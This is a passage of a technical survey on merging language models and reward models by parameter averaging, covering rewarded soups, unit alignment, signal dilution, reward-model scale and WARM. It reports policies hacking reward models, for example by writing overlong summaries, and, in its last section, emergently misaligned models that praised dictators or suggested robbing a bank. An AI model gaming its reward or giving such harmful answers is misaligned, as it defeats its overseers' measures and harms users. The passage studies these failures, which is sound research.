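The same paper compares parameter averages with products in practice. Shi and colleagues trained three copies of a LLaMA-2 7B assistant, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and combined them at ten weightings. They report a 12.8% advantage for the product, a figure that comes from the equal weighting alone:

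| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Parameter average | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Humour parent alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Across the ten weightings, the product won seven times and the parameter average won three. The average was more helpful than the product at every weighting, but less harmless and less funny. It won only at weightings that put at least 40% on helpfulness. So the same nominal weights produce different compromises under the two methods, and some of the 12.8% may reflect that difference rather than worse trade-offs.

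The last row of the table counts against both methods, because an agent that cared only about the mean of these three scores would have behaved like the humour parent rather than either merged model. This doesn't prove that the product failed, since it is supposed to maximise reward minus the KL penalty, and the humour parent may have drifted further from the reference policy. But it does show that one merged model can beat another and still be a poor way to maximise the agreed sum.

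Other comparisons are closer. Xie and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-2 7B and scored each across the whole range of trade-offs, where higher is better. The parameter average scored 1.06 against the product's 1.08 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.12 against 1.09 for helpfulness and humour, and 0.61 against 0.62 for two qualities of summaries. *Merge and Guide* (2025) tests the linear approximation on value models, which predict how much reward a partly written reply will earn. Averaging the value models' parameters and using the result to guide a language model gave nearly the same trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness as averaging the separate models' predictions.

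The methods give different results when the weights are extreme. Weights such as 5 and −4 made the product more harmful, but they made the parameter average repeat a single word. Such weights make the updates several times larger, so the linear approximation no longer applies.

### Parents that conflict less

If conflict between goals pushes the parents apart, reducing the conflict should make them easier to merge. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VC-Soup* by filtering the training data, which consists of pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. They scored both replies with a reward model for each value, and kept the pair only if the scores for the different values were broadly consistent in favouring the preferred reply. They then trained one copy of LLaMA-2 7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and averaged their parameters.

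| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful parent, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmless parent, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpful parent, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmless parent, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Average of these two | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The average of the filtered parents is better on both measures than the average of the unfiltered ones, and it is even more helpful than its own helpful parent. Xu and colleagues credit better linear mode connectivity. They show that merging adds at most

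½ · λ(1 − λ) · K · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

to the weighted average of the parents' losses, where K is a limit on the curvature. Halving the distance between the parents therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. The filtered parents did lie closer together, and their updates pointed in more similar directions. Filtering also leaves less data to train on, however, which could by itself have kept the updates short.

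Judging by the table, most of the improvement seems to have come simply from the filtered parents being better to begin with. We can check by comparing each merge with choosing one of its parents at random, with the odds set to match the merge's harmlessness on average. For the unfiltered parents, random choice would give an average helpfulness of about −0.4, while merging gave 1.62, a gain of about 2 points. For the filtered parents, the figures are 1.45 and 2.20, a gain of only about 0.75. By this measure, merging did more for the unfiltered parents, which conflicted more, although the result was still worse.

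The ordinary soup looked weaker when honesty was added as a third value. Its mean score over the three values was 0.19, while the honesty parent alone scored 1.47. With filtered data, the soup scored 2.39. But stricter filtering made the parents more alike, which narrowed the range of trade-offs that averaging could reach. With filtering, as with Xie and colleagues' mixed rewards, much of the compromise happens during training rather than averaging.

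### Newer uses

The controlled comparisons of soups with direct training or with the product used language models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Developers have since applied the method to more ambitious systems, though with less attention to conflicting goals. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an equal average of two adapters for an image generator. One adapter was trained with extra rewards to discourage reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend), and the other was trained without them. The two runs had specialised in different aspects of image quality, and the developers found that their strengths were still complementary after averaging.

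*ACLArena* (2026) merges versions of an agent that specialise in different skills. It compares equal shares, shares tuned for the best overall performance, and larger shares for skills on which performance is weak. The last method sets λ much as the quadratic case suggests, because a skill gets a larger share when its update is too weak to keep its effect in an equal average, whether or not anyone values that skill more.

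## When averaging parameters destroys what both agents could do

Rewarded soups average agents whose parameters stay close to those of a shared pretrained network. When the agents' parameters are further apart, averaging can erase a goal that both agents have.

Suppose a summariser chooses between a faithful summary and an invented one, and its logit for the faithful summary is higher by ab, where a and b are two of its parameters. One such summariser has a = 2 and b = 1, and another has a = −2 and b = −1. In both, ab = 2, so each chooses the faithful summary 88% of the time. Averaging their parameters gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged summariser chooses each summary half the time.

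Changing λ doesn't help much. The merged preference has strength 2(1 − 2λ)², so giving the second parent a share of only 20% lowers it from 2 to 0.72, and the merged summariser then picks the faithful summary 67% of the time. Both parents preferred faithful summaries, so this result is neither a compromise between their goals nor a mixture of them. If the rest of the network survives, the merged summariser can still write both kinds of summary and might pass every test of competence, because it has lost only its preference between them.

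Multiplying out the average shows what went wrong:

(a₁ + a₂)/2 · (b₁ + b₂)/2 = ¼(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

The first two terms are the parents' own products. The other two, the cross terms, multiply one parent's a by the other parent's b, which were never trained together. In the example, the parents' own products contribute 1 and the cross terms contribute −1. If the parents had nearly the same a and nearly the same b, all four terms would be nearly equal and the average would be nearly right.

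### Different parameters, same behaviour

Reordering hidden units causes the same problem in larger networks. The two networks that computed vividness minus errors cancelled exactly because their units were in opposite orders. In a larger network, the cross terms are more likely to add noise. When a linear network with L hidden layers is averaged with a copy whose hidden units are in a random order, the parents' own terms keep only (½)^L of the original output, which is less than a thousandth for ten layers. The rest of the output comes from connections between mismatched units. Wider layers don't help, because a random reordering leaves an average of one unit per layer in its original place, however many units the layer has. Real networks aren't linear, and many have connections that skip layers, so this fraction is only a rough guide.

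The attention layers of a transformer have almost exactly the ab problem. Shi and colleagues flipped the signs of the two sets of parameters that produce a layer's queries and keys, which the layer multiplies together. Averaging the flipped layer equally with the original makes the queries and keys zero, so the merged layer gives every token the same influence.

Shi and colleagues merged two copies of the language model T5-large, which they had trained for relevance and for factual accuracy. The merge didn't collapse, probably because they flipped only the last two layers.

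### Two cheetahs with similar goals

Ordinary training, without deliberate sign flips, can also produce parents that average badly. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a method for training a set of policies that each balance several teachers' preferences differently. In an appendix, they test whether training one policy per teacher and averaging the parameters would be enough.

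The agent is a simulated cheetah that earns reward for moving forward and pays a penalty for effort. Teacher A gives these two quantities weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both teachers are programs that compare pairs of short clips. Adikari and colleagues trained a reward model on each teacher's comparisons and then a policy on each reward model, starting both policies from the same parameters. They averaged all the parameters of the two networks that choose actions, and scored the result by each teacher's true formula, over five random seeds and ten evaluation episodes. Since both returns are known mixtures of the same two quantities, we can also work out the reward for forward motion and the penalty for effort:

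| λ | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return | Forward motion | Effort penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 | 4,025 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 | 1,815 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 | 1,463 | 146 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 | 1,597 | 154 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 | 4,189 | 213 |

As λ increases, both teachers' returns fall by about two-thirds and then recover. If λ controlled a compromise, teacher A's return would fall while teacher B's rose. Results varied a good deal at λ = 0.2, where teacher A's return had a standard deviation of 549, but the drop in the middle is much larger than that.

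Conflict between the teachers can't explain the drop. Forward motion contributes thousands of points and effort only about 200, so both teachers' main goal is to make the cheetah run. At λ = ½, the cheetah earns 36% as much for moving forward as it does at λ = 0.2 but incurs 70% of the effort penalty. It uses nearly twice as much effort for the same progress, so the average did not settle on a slower, more economical gait.

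The table omits the parents themselves (λ = 0 and λ = 1), so we don't know how much performance the merge lost. The parents may not have been good runners. In the paper's main experiments, a single policy trained on the mean of the two learned rewards made little progress. Adikari and colleagues report a score of 4,886 for LEMUR's best compromise on a measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher, while the best of the averages would score about 1,840. But LEMUR could choose among six policies, so the comparison favours it. The safest conclusion is that performance dipped sharply between these two parents on one task.

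The simulated humanoids in the rewarded-soups experiments had a similar pair of goals, speed with and without a penalty for effort, and averaging their parameters worked well. So the goals themselves don't seem to be the problem.

### Why a shared start can fail

Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only when the parent agents stay in one linearly connected region of parameter space. The cheetah agents evidently did not, even though they started from the same parameters. A likely reason is that those shared parameters were random rather than taken from a pretrained network.

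*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were linearly connected, while networks trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random parameters. A barrier means that performance drops partway along the straight line between the two networks' parameters.

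The ab example suggests why. Suppose two agents both start at a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, and training pushes ab towards 2. If an early random nudge raises the first agent's a to 0.11, gradient descent takes that agent to about a = b = 1.41. If a nudge lowers the second agent's a to 0.09, gradient descent takes it to about a = b = −1.41. Both agents reach the goal, but their shared start didn't determine which solution each would find, and the two solutions again average to about zero.

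Now suppose pretraining has already taken both agents to a = 1.5 and b = 1. Fine-tuning might move one to (1.6, 1.25) and the other to (2, 1). Both products are 2, and averaging the parameters gives a product of 2.025. This works because pretraining made both parameters positive, and fine-tuning could reach 2 without changing their signs. In a large network, pretraining similarly gives each hidden unit a role, which fine-tuning mostly adjusts. A randomly initialised unit has no useful role yet, so small differences in training can give it quite different roles in the two agents. Reinforcement learning probably makes this worse, because a policy's early behaviour affects what it tries next, and so what it learns from.

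On this account, the shared pretraining need not be related to the final task. *Merging Decision Transformers* offers some support. It found that policies for simulated robots can merge better if they all start from the same small language model, trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers also tried continuing the language training alongside the robot training and penalising distance from the starting parameters, both of which should help keep the units in their original roles.

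### Aligning the units first

If the parents' hidden units are in different orders, we can try to reorder one parent's units before averaging. An earlier method, Git Re-Basin, compares how the units in two networks respond to inputs, pairs each unit with its best match, and reorders one network's units to match the other's, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing connections with it.

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to robots. The aim is for each robot in a fleet to learn from its own experience and then share its parameters, which takes megabytes a day instead of the terabytes needed to share the data. Many of the policies are recurrent networks, whose hidden units also have connections that carry information from one moment to the next, so any reordering of the units has to apply to those connections too.

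The Fleet-Merge method learns the reordering. It starts with "soft" reorderings that can blend several units, and adjusts them so that networks on the line between a parent and the current average do well on that parent's own data. It then rounds each blend to a true reordering, recomputes the average and repeats. All the parents align to the same average, so their order doesn't affect the result.

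Wang and colleagues measure the barrier between two policies by how far performance falls below the policies' average at the worst point on the line between them. Alignment made this barrier much smaller for tasks with tools such as hammers and spatulas, and almost removed it for some tasks in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They report that Fleet-Merge beat other merging methods by more than 50%. By merging repeatedly during training, they also produced a single policy for all 50 tasks. This is easier than merging two finished agents because the policies have less time to drift apart between merges.

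Alignment can fix only the mismatches it searches for, so the right search depends on the architecture. The ab agent has no units to reorder and needs a sign flip. Wang and colleagues found that searching over all invertible mixings of the hidden quantities worked best for linear controllers, where any such mixing leaves behaviour unchanged if later layers undo it. For ordinary nonlinear networks, leaving the blends unrounded made the merge worse.

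A more basic limit is that a unit in one parent may have no counterpart in the other. If two cheetahs run with different gaits, reordering one network's units won't turn its gait into the other's. Adikari and colleagues averaged the cheetahs without aligning their units first, so we don't know whether the dip came from mismatched units or different gaits.

### Parts that survive because nothing uses them

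Some parts of a network can be merged with less damage than others, but that doesn't always mean the parent networks learned the same thing. *Merging Decision Transformers* also tested small transformer policies trained separately, from random starting parameters, on recordings of expert behaviour. Each policy controlled one of three simulated bodies: a cheetah, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker. Because the bodies differ, the input and output layers had to stay separate, but the researchers could merge all the layers in between.

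Averaging the entire transformer brought performance close to zero. Averaging only the attention layers did far less damage, and the cheetah and the walker could even swap all their attention parameters without losing performance. This might mean that both had learned to attend to the past in the same way.

But the researchers then replaced the attention parameters with random numbers. The cheetah's score went from 89.9 to 90.1 and the walker's from 109.4 to 109.7, so neither policy had been using attention. The score of the hopper, which had exchanged attention parameters less successfully, fell from 108.8 to 67.1. After training on a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings, the cheetah's policy did depend on attention, and random parameters cut its score from 88.6 to 41.0. A merge can therefore leave behaviour intact because the merged parameters had no effect on it, and the damage may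 appear in situations where the agent does use them.

Further training can repair some of the loss. In a procedure called Merge-Freeze-Finetune, the researchers averaged parts of the cheetah and hopper policies, froze those parts, and retrained the rest separately for each body:

| Shared part | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 101% | 101% |
| Averaged attention and main processing layers | 90% | 98% |
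| Entire averaged transformer | 61% | 86% |
| Entire hopper transformer | 100% | 3% |
| Entire cheetah transformer | 48% | 100% |

The percentages compare each policy with its performance before merging. Averaging the entire transformer gave no better mean performance than giving the cheetah's transformer to both bodies. In the second row, each body keeps its own copy of a few scaling parameters, about a quarter of one percent of the total, and performance is much better. Much of the average was evidently still useful to both bodies once each had its own scaling. However, this procedure needs each parent's training data, and it produces two policies that share parts rather than one agent with a compromise goal.

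### Diluted updates

A merge can also weaken what the parents learned without scrambling it. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied three agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. One specialised in coding, one in using software tools and one in remembering long documents. Training changed 3.2% of the coding agent's parameters by more than a tiny threshold, compared with 46.2% for the tool agent and 54.3% for the memory agent.

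About 41% of the parameters that the tool agent changed, and 48% of those that the memory agent changed, were unchanged in the other two agents. A plain average of the three agents divides each of these unique changes by three, because it averages one update with two zeros. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test how much it matters, they added only one agent's unique changes to the starting model. The model improved at that agent's specialty and got almost no worse at other tasks, but the improvement dropped sharply when they shrank the changes to a third of their size.

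Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging, averages a parameter only over the agents that changed it and keeps unique changes at full size. A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes, by up to 20%, to make up for what averaging costs elsewhere. Averaging the four scores that they report in each specialty gives:

| Model | Coding | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
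| Specialist | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Simple linear combination | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

The simple combination kept about a third of the tool specialist's gain and just over 60% of the memory specialist's. RAM+ matched or beat all three specialists. Coding lost nothing in either merge, perhaps because the memory agent had become as good at coding as the coding agent. Dilution also depends on the merging method. Another method, which randomly drops some of each update and enlarges the rest, averaged 63.3 over all twelve scores, compared with 66.6 for RAM+ and 58.3 for the simple combination.

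For skills, dilution is clearly a fault, because an agent can both code well and use tools well. But when goals conflict, an equal compromise is meant to weaken each parent's influence. The product rule halves each parent's change to the logits, which corresponds to averaging the rewards. Keeping both changes at full size corresponds to adding the rewards without raising the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The balance between the goals stays the same, but the merged agent pursues both more strongly than it would under averaging.

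Reinforced Agent Merging can also change the balance of influence between parents. It keeps a change at full size if only one parent changed that parameter, and averages the changes if more than one did. A parent whose changes overlap less with the others' therefore gets more influence. Nobody bargained over this extra influence, and neither λ nor the bargaining weight describes it.

### Agents that behave alike for different reasons

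Starting from the same pretrained model helps parents average well, but Juneja and colleagues found that it isn't always enough. They compared copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting values of a final layer. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't.

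The copies did similarly well on ordinary examples but very differently on sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. Some copies answered yes whenever the two sentences contained the same words. Others used grammatical structure, although they also had shortcuts of their own. Juneja and colleagues averaged pairs drawn from the five best and five worst copies on a test of the shared-words shortcut. Copies with the same strategy were linearly connected, but copies with different strategies tended to have a barrier between them, even on ordinary examples that both copies handled well. Similar clusters appeared on two other tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging grammar.

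The clusters formed during fine-tuning. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted from the shortcut cluster to the other one, but those near the centre became more separate as training continued. The clusters also performed somewhat differently on ordinary examples, so strategy may not be the only difference between them.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that two networks use different mechanisms if they aren't linearly connected. It counts networks as mechanistically similar if their outputs ignore the same changes to the input, such as a change of background in a picture. The claim can be true only if we allow for symmetries, since the two ab parents behave identically and yet averaging their parameters doesn't preserve that behaviour.

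With that allowance, a failed merge is useful evidence. Suppose two summarisers both write faithful summaries on every test we have. If their average does badly on those tests, even after we align their parameters, they probably produce faithful summaries in different ways. One might check claims against the post while the other copies long stretches of it. We can't tell from the failed merge which summariser does which, or whether the difference matters to their goals, but it is a reason to look further.

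A successful merge is much weaker evidence that the parents are alike. Suppose a summariser scores each candidate summary as p × accuracy + q × overlap with the post, and accuracy and overlap happen to be equal in every test. One parent scores only accuracy (p = 1, q = 0) and the other scores only overlap (p = 0, q = 1). Every weighted average of the two gives the same scores as the parents on every test, so there is no barrier. But if a post quotes a false rumour before correcting it, a summary that copies the rumour has high overlap and low accuracy. The equal average gives overlap half the weight, so it partly rewards copying the rumour, although the tests gave no sign that either parent rewarded copying.

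Two agents may also merge smoothly because they share the same fault. Lubana and colleagues show that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a misleading feature it learned earlier. Two agents fine-tuned from such a network could both keep that reliance, and their merge would not reveal it.

Even parents with the same strategy can produce an average that behaves differently from them in unfamiliar cases. When Juneja and colleagues averaged pairs of copies that relied on shared words, the averages had a much lower loss on the trick sentences than either parent, although they weren't consistently more accurate. This change was mostly an improvement, but a change that appears only on unusual inputs could just as easily be harmful, and the tests that the parents passed wouldn't detect it.

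## Averaging reward models

Developers can also merge goals before training an agent. They train a reward model for each party, average the two models' parameters, and then train a single policy on the averaged model's scores.

Averaging reward models separates the goal from the skill, whereas merging two agents can damage both. A policy that starts training after the merge learns its skills from the merged model's scores, so it can become very good at producing whatever that model rewards. If averaging has distorted the scores, the policy may become a fluent summariser with a goal that neither party wanted. But the parties have a better chance of noticing the problem before training, because a reward model gives an explicit score to any summary, and they can check how the merged model ranks the vivid, dull and lively ones.

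### When averaging is exact

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction for the next token. The earlier layers turn the prompt and the reply into a list of features, φ. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is v · φ, where v is the list of final weights. If two reward models have the same φ and differ only in v, then

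((1 − λ)v₁ + λv₂) · φ = (1 − λ)r₁ + λr₂.

When two reward models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their rewards exactly, just as it averages the logits of two such policies. Suppose the features are vividness and number of errors, with final weights of 3 and −1 in the first model and 1 and −5 in the second. A summary with a vividness of 4 and two errors scores 10 from the first model and −6 from the second. The equal average of the models has weights of 2 and −3 and gives the summary a score of 2, halfway between the original scores.

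Fine-tuning usually changes the features too, and then the cross terms return. Suppose both models detect length, but only the first detects vividness and only the second detects errors. Averaging the parameters equally halves both the strength of the vividness feature and its weight in the final score, because the second model contributes nothing to either. Vividness therefore counts for a quarter of what it did in the first model, whereas averaging the two models' scores would leave it at half. The same happens to errors, while length keeps its full effect. The merged model's score therefore depends more on the features its parents share than an average of their scores would.

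### Scale as a hidden bargaining weight

The problem of utility scales arises even in the exact case. Suppose the first model scores reply A above reply B by 1, and the second scores B above A by 2. Their equal average scores B above A by 0.5. If the first model's final weights are multiplied by 5, it still ranks every pair of replies as before, so its measured accuracy is unchanged. But it now scores A above B by 5, and the average scores A above B by 1.5, even though λ is still ½.

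The clip-maximiser at least knew whether it was counting clips singly or by the dozen. A reward model's unit comes out of its training. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of replies, assuming that people prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A margin of 1 then means a 73% chance that people prefer A, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of 5 means 99.3%. The margin measures how predictable the labellers' choice is, not how much they care about it. A trivial spelling mistake that all labellers dislike therefore produces a larger margin than a dangerous piece of medical advice that splits them 73 to 27.

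If the labels are perfectly consistent, the training loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labellers' choice. The scale of the rewards then depends on things like the learning rate and when the developers stopped training. One party could therefore gain influence over the merged model just by training its reward model for longer.

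Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, show that differences in scale can matter a lot even between reward models with the same architecture. They trained three reward models on different kinds of questions about images, and used a router to choose which model would score each answer. They standardised each model's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A policy trained on these scores answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% without standardising. Standardising equalises variances, as in the bargain over clips and tacks, so it also sets an exchange rate that the parties may not have discussed.

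Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the three reward models. Training on the average of their scores gave 62.7%, and training on a reward model with averaged parameters gave 69.7%. Both were worse than the starting policy, which got 76.4% with no training on rewards. The reward models were specialists on questions that have right answers, so this experiment is more about lost expertise than conflicting goals. Still, averaging parameters worked better here than averaging scores, which is a reason not to treat it as merely an approximation of averaging scores.

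### Many models of the same preferences

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged up to ten reward models to make one that is harder to exploit. A policy trained for long enough on a single reward model tends to hack it, for example by writing long summaries because the reward model scores them too highly.

All the reward models learned from the same preference data, pairs of Reddit post summaries that a larger language model had compared. The training runs differed only in details such as the order of the examples, the learning rate and the exact starting checkpoint.

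A separate, larger reward model scored the policies. The scores of policies trained on a single reward model rose and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, though averaging ten did not raise the peak score above that reached with six. The language model that had labelled the training data rated a policy trained on six averaged models above one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time. Because the labeller was also the judge, this is good evidence that the policy matched the labeller's preferences better, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

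The researchers then swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. Averaging two models' parameters reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than averaging their scores did. Parameter averaging was also more accurate on summaries from new sources, though by less than a percentage point.

Their explanation generalises the example of vividness and length. Suppose each training run has a probability p of learning some feature. The feature's influence is proportional to p if we average the scores of many runs, but to p² if we average the parameters, because the feature and its final weight each shrink by a factor of p. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods, while one that a tenth of the runs learn keeps 10% when we average scores and 1% when we average parameters. Each run memorises wrong labels in its own way, so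 averaging the parameters removes much of what it memorised.

This argument implies a problem for conflicting goals. Whatever is peculiar to one run is probably a mistake if all the runs have the same target, but it may be what one party wanted if the runs belong to different parties. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models from different groups of labellers, but they didn't test this. They also note that averaging won't remove a fault that all the models share, such as rewarding length.

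*UMM-RM* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single reward model. It trains several expert sub-networks and then merges them into one by weighted averaging, which made the reward model harder to hack.

Merging can also damage abilities a reward model needs, such as recognising what is in a picture, even when the model still predicts people's preferences fairly well. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) averaged a reward model for generated images with the vision-language model it started from. The averaged models predicted preferences better than a straight line between the two original models' scores would suggest, though no better than the reward model alone. On image understanding, they scored below the line.

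### Value models for different goals

The value models in *Merge and Guide* had different goals. The method multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by exp(γV), where V is the value model's prediction and γ sets the strength of the guidance. It then picks the token with the highest product.

*Merge and Guide* compares guidance from averaged predictions with guidance from averaged parameters on LLaMA-2 7B, measuring the whole range of trade-offs, so higher is better:

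| Guidance | Helpfulness and humour | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Faithfulness and summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| Averaged predictions | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |
| Averaged parameters | 10.09 | 7.04 | 2.50 |

The merged value model came within 8% of the averaged predictions on every pair. However, the language model was already merged to suit each weighting and did nearly as well without guidance, so a fairer measure is how much of the improvement from guidance merging kept. It kept 42% for helpfulness and humour and 54% for helpfulness and harmlessness. On summaries, the merged value model did slightly worse than no guidance.

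Merging made the balance between the goals slightly easier to control. On summaries, changing the weights moved both rewards in the right direction in 98% of comparisons, compared with 95% for averaged predictions. The two methods tied on the other pairs.

*Merge and Guide* assumes that a merged value model can score replies on a different scale as long as it ranks them in a similar order. This assumption is fine for choosing between two replies, but if merging halves every reward, a policy trained with a KL penalty will behave as if β had doubled.

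The choice of goals also matters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of replies the same way. For dialogue, they agreed less often than chance, so improving one score usually lowered the other. For summaries of Reddit posts, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the two rewards were almost independent. Merging two rewards for summaries is therefore a fairly weak test of how merging handles conflicting goals.

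### Opposed preferences

In an experiment by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, users disagreed completely. The researchers simulated 40 users who compared pairs of replies that differed either in level (elementary or PhD) or in humour. Ten users preferred elementary and humorous replies, and the other three combinations of tastes had ten users each. In each round, five users trained copies of a small reward model on their own labels, and a server averaged the copies to give the starting point for the next round. After 200 rounds, the researchers compared the result with reward models trained in the ordinary way:

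| Reward model | Accuracy | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each group | 92.2% | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| One model trained on pooled labels | 50.5% | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Repeated averaging | 50.4% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

No single model could do much better than 50%, because every preference had as many opponents as supporters. But the pooled model was confident in its choices, while the averaged model scored the options almost equally. The separate models were far too confident. A margin of 22.9 implies odds of more than eight billion to one, but these models were wrong 8% of the time.

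After ten more training steps on a single user's labels, the averaged model's accuracy rose to 93% on average, while the pooled model's reached only 52%. Evidently the averaged model had kept what the users shared, the ability to recognise level and humour, and their opposite verdicts had mostly cancelled out, just as final weights of +1 and −1 average to zero.

The opposing preferences didn't cancel completely, though, and left a tilt that nobody had agreed to. The averaged model matched the group that liked humorous, PhD-level replies about 80% of the time, and the opposite group about 20%. The differences in reward were small, but a policy might still learn a firm preference from them, because methods such as GRPO divide rewards by their spread.

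The tilt became much stronger when the groups were unequal in size. When 30 of the 40 users preferred elementary replies, the average margins rose to about 27. The model agreed with the elementary and humorous group 98% of the time and with the PhD-level and serious group only about 10% of the time. The majority's preference almost completely determined the level of the replies, and the model also favoured humour, even though the users were evenly split on it. Training for 400 rounds reduced the imbalance, as did drawing users equally from each group.

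Repeated averaging is less disruptive than merging two finished reward models, because the copies have little time to diverge between rounds. Kim and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the averaged scores. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) did examine the resulting language models. It found that methods with a single reward model for users with conflicting preferences tended to favour harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and that letting the reward model vary with the user improved both.

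### Keeping the disagreement

An average also hides how much the reward models' scores differed. A summary that both models score at 5 has the same average as one that they score at 10 and 0. Developers who keep the models separate can see the difference and, for example, give less reward where the scores diverge.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes treating disagreement between reward functions as uncertainty about which is correct. For example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A reward function learned from her words favours toast, and one learned from her behaviour favours cake. At least one of them is wrong, but neither represents any uncertainty, and nor does their sum. The sum favours whichever reward function has the larger scale. In a simulated kitchen with the reward for toast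 set at 1 and the reward for cake varied from 0.01 to 0.7, an agent that followed the sum always made toast.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, produces a range of possible reward functions instead. It simulates a set of action sequences, with a random share b coming from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second. It then finds the reward function that best explains the whole set as the work of one agent, and repeats this with other values of b. An agent that is unsure which of these rewards is right has a reason to keep its options open. In the kitchen, it should make dough, which both cake and toast need, and then wait for more information. The toast reward overwhelmed the cake reward less often with this method than with methods that mix the reward numbers directly, but the agent sometimes did nothing.

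Each reward function in the range leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviours, so by Alice's true preferences it does at least as well as the worse of the two. Summing the rewards doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the vivid and dull summaries both mention the post's date, which neither reward function scores, and the lively summary leaves it out. Maximising the sum produces the lively summary, so readers who need the date lose information that both original behaviours included.

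But the same guarantee rules out the lively summary even when nothing is wrong with it. The vivid and dull summaries each total 10 for approval and faithfulness, and the lively one totals 14, so no mixture of the first two can match it. This caution makes sense when the two reward functions are conflicting evidence about what one person wants. If they instead represent two parties who each know what they want, both would lose the option that made merging worthwhile.

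## Which learned traits survive a merge

Most of the merges so far combined goals that were chosen deliberately, such as helpfulness or running fast. Fine-tuning can also give a model unintended traits, and a merge combines those too. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang,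 Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

Not every model reacts like this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust. But some small models trained on bad advice show it clearly enough for use in experiments.

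*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tests what merging does to a trait that training never aimed at, using adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter gives harmful answers both in its own field (the narrow trait) and to general questions (the broad trait). The questions for the two traits match, so a general question about being bored has a counterpart from someone bored while waiting in a bank.

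A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Retention is the merged model's rate of misaligned answers divided by the original adapter's, so if the rate falls from 20% to 10%, retention is 50%.

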